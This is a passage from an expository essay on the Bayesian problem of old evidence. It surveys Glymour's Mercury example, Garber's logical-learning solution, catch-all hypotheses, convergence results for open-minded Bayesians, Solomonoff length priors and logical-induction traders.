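Glymour's best-known example is the planet Mercury. The point of its orbit closest to the Sun, the perihelion, slowly moves, and Newton's theory could not account for all of this movement. Astronomers had known about the anomaly for more than half a century when Einstein showed in 1915 that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, explained it. Einstein and others took this as strong support for the theory. Let E be the anomaly and T the theory. The argument is:

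1. E confirms T only if P(T | E) is greater than P(T).
2. Astronomers already knew E when Einstein proposed T, so P(E) = 1.
3. If P(E) = 1, then P(E | T) = 1 as well.
4. By Bayes' theorem, P(T | E) = P(T) × 1 / 1 = P(T).
5. So E does not confirm T.

Jefferys says in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data* that the argument contains an elementary error. Statisticians don't follow the argument in practice. They calculate a likelihood from the hypothesis, and if the coin is fair, the twelve bits have a probability of 1/4,096 whether or not anyone has seen them. However, this likelihood belongs to a probability measure that ignores what the statistician now knows, so she still has to explain why her present beliefs should depend on it.

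The usual explanation is that E confirms T if learning E would have raised the probability of T for someone who didn't already know E. Garber accepts that some version of this counterfactual account can explain why Mercury's orbit is still good evidence for a theory that physicists already believe. But it isn't always clear what the person's other probabilities would have been. For example, the person who noticed that "110 repeats" would probably never have thought of that hypothesis without seeing the twelve bits.

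The counterfactual answer also doesn't explain how Einstein's confidence actually rose in 1915. Garber suggests that Einstein learned that T implies E. This is a fact of logic, so a logically omniscient person would have known it from the start. Garber therefore proposes relaxing the requirement of logical omniscience, so that people can be uncertain about what a theory implies.

For example, suppose a physicist gives T a probability of 0.1. She thinks there is a 0.6 chance that T implies the anomaly if T is true, but only a 0.2 chance if T is false, since a false theory is less likely to imply a known fact. When she finds that T does imply the anomaly, her probability for T rises to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18), or 0.25. If she had considered the implication equally likely in both cases, the discovery would not have changed her probability for T. A looser rule that only requires her beliefs to be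 coherent again after the discovery would allow her confidence in T to rise or fall.

Later philosophers extended Garber's approach to cover theories that make old evidence probable without implying it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that two leading proposals of this kind are either unsound or poorly motivated.

Garber doesn't think that old evidence should always raise confidence in a hypothesis. If someone designs a hypothesis to fit evidence E, finding that it fits E should not make them more confident in it, because the initial probability already reflects the fit. Otherwise they count E twice. Suppose a person gives "110 repeats" a probability of 0.5 because of the twelve bits, and divides the rest equally between θ = 1/2 and θ = 2/3. If she then conditionalizes on the same twelve bits, her probability for "110 repeats" rises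 to 0.9996, although she has learned nothing new.

### A hypothesis that had no prior

Glymour's argument assumes that T had some probability before anyone considered the evidence. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, point out that a new hypothesis usually has none, because nobody included it in the model. In the standard theory, its probability is therefore 0 and stays 0.

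They illustrate this with a food inspector who secretly tests five dishes at a restaurant. She thinks each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is 10^(−10) for a careful kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one, so if the two hypotheses started out equal, the odds for carelessness are now more than three million to one. But five infected dishes would be surprising even in a careless kitchen. It then occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, in which case every test would be positive. Without ordering any more food, she concludes that contaminated strips are the best explanation.

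Wenmackers and Romeijn make room for such ideas by adding a catch-all hypothesis, which contains every probability measure not yet proposed. When someone proposes one, it leaves the catch-all and receives a prior, as if it had been on the list from the beginning. The inspector then applies Bayes' theorem to the five old results. If the three explicit hypotheses have equal priors, contaminated strips are then 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

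Adding a hypothesis doesn't change the odds between the old ones. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) traces this procedure to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who called it "extending the conversation". In the twelve-bit example, a person who has considered only the two coins gives θ = 2/3 odds of 1.97 to 1. If she now adds "110 repeats" with a retroactive prior of 0.01, the odds between the coins stay at 1.97 to 1, and the new hypothesis has a posterior of 0.965, the same as if she had thought of it before the first toss.

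The catch-all makes no definite predictions, so it has no definite likelihood, and any number for its prior would be a guess. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore leave both unspecified. The inspector's resulting probabilities are conditional on the supposition that one of her explicit hypotheses is true. The philosopher John Earman had worried that later theories would get smaller and smaller shares of the catch-all's prior until they had no chance of success. Wenmackers and Romeijn reply that this can't happen if that prior has no definite value.

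### An endless supply of hypotheses that fit

Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, found the opposite danger, that new hypotheses get too much probability. An ordinary Bayesian whose list includes the true hypothesis will, with probability 1, eventually predict each next bit as well as that hypothesis does. This is still true if she adds a finite number of hypotheses later, but it can fail if she keeps adding them forever.

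Suppose that the coin is fair, and that a Bayesian gives the hypothesis that it is fair a prior of 1/2 and the catch-all the other 1/2. After twelve bits, someone proposes a hypothesis that gives those twelve bits a probability of 1 and gives each later bit a 0.9 probability of being 1. Even with a prior of only 1/4, the new hypothesis is now 2,048 times as probable as the true one, so the Bayesian predicts a 1 with a probability of about 0.9. The new hypothesis's advantage will shrink as more bits arrive, but someone can then propose another that fits everything so far.

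Giving each new hypothesis half the prior of the one before doesn't prevent this. Waiting for one more toss before proposing a hypothesis doubles its advantage over the fair coin, which makes up for the halved prior. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that her predictions can fail to converge in this way even though the true hypothesis keeps its share of the prior.

Sterkenburg and de Heide's solution is to give new hypotheses no credit for old data. They replace the likelihood that a new hypothesis would assign to the past bits with the probability that the Bayesian's own predictions gave those bits, so the hypothesis's posterior equals its prior when it joins the list. In effect, the new hypothesis is a specialist that has been asleep until then. If the total prior for new hypotheses is also limited, the Bayesian's predictions for the next bit converge to the true probabilities once the true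 hypothesis is on the list. Sterkenburg and de Heide leave open whether the same holds for predictions about the whole future.

With this rule, "110 repeats" would have a probability of 0.01 after the twelve bits that suggested it, not 0.965. If the pattern had continued, its probability would have reached 0.96 after twelve more bits. Under the same rule, Mercury's orbit doesn't raise the probability of general relativity, because the orbit was known before the theory. The rule secures convergence by not counting such evidence, so it can't explain how known evidence supports a new theory, which Glymour wanted Bayesians to explain.

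But the guarantee applies to someone who must accept every proposed hypothesis. Sterkenburg and de Heide note that scientists normally look for new hypotheses only when the current ones don't seem to fit. A person who proposes few hypotheses, and gives low priors to those that seem designed to fit the old data, has less reason to ignore that data.

### Paying for length

Solomonoff induction includes every program as a hypothesis from the start, even those nobody has thought of. For scientists, who can consider only a few hypotheses at a time, Rathmanner and Hutter recommend giving a new hypothesis the usual prior for its length, then updating it on all the old data as if it had been included from the start. They expect this prior to penalize hypotheses that fit the data only through complicated additions, such as the epicycles astronomers used to keep the Earth at the centre of the universe.

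The thirteenth bit illustrates the penalty. On the extended toy machine, the program for the unbroken pattern has eight bits and the program for the pattern with an exception at position 13 has fifteen. The alternative to both is a fair coin with a prior weight of 1/2. After twelve bits, the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of the unbroken pattern over the coin. After the unexpected 0, the pattern with the exception fits all thirteen bits, but the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of the coin because the pattern's inventor used more bits to describe it than it saves. Two further correct predictions would make the odds 2 to 1 in favour of the pattern with the exception.

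This penalty replaces pre-specification only if someone chooses the machine before seeing the data, because even the most contrived rule has a short program on some machine.

### Paying only for later bets

In logical induction, a trader earns nothing from events before it joins the market. If the trader that bets on every third bit joins after the twelfth bit, it misses the $1.60 it could have earned from the first four 0s. A trader based on general relativity would earn nothing for explaining Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had already measured, but it could have profited by betting on the bending of starlight, which they measured in 1919.

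Old evidence can still affect prices indirectly, because a trader can check a theory against everything proved so far and bet more if it fits. But the trader's budget and its weight in TradingFirm don't depend on that fit. Garrabrant and colleagues nevertheless include the use of old evidence in their list of what people should want from a reasoner with limited computing power.

Richard Ngo thinks that scientific practice lies between Solomonoff induction and logical induction. Scientists give a theory some credit for explaining known facts, but much more for predicting new ones. They have good reason to do so, because the theory's author may have built the known facts into it. This does no harm in Solomonoff induction, which penalizes longer programs, so a bit that improves the fit to the data by more than its penalty must capture something real. But scientists can't reliably measure a theory's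 length. Even when its equations are short, applying them requires further assumptions, which can contain a lot of hidden complexity.

This argument explains why new predictions are so valuable without making the date of the evidence important in itself. If a scientist underestimates the length of a theory by ten bits, she overestimates its prior by a factor of 1,024. She can't detect the mistake from the old data, because the bits she missed may be what makes the theory fit. Ten correct predictions of new fair-coin tosses would offset the overestimate. Someone who could measure length exactly would not need to treat old and new data differently.

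### The type or the updating rule

The type of a hypothesis doesn't determine whether old evidence counts. Wenmackers and Romeijn, and Sterkenburg and de Heide, both use probability measures as hypotheses, but "110 repeats" ends up at 0.965 by one rule and 0.01 by the other. The rules differ only in the likelihood they assign to a new hypothesis on past data. Under the second rule, a measure gets credit in much the same way as a trader, although it is a different kind of object.

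The type of hypothesis does determine whether there is a score on the old data to count. A probability measure assigns a definite probability to the twelve bits, and a labelling function makes a definite number of errors on them. A program also has a length, which is a natural starting point for its prior once the machine is fixed. A set of measures, such as "every third bit is 0", has no single likelihood, so its score on the old data depends on how one combines its members.

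A trader's past profits depend on past prices. In a logical inductor, the trader's own orders would have changed those prices, which would have changed the other traders' orders. Calculating what it would have earned would require rerunning the whole market from the first day.
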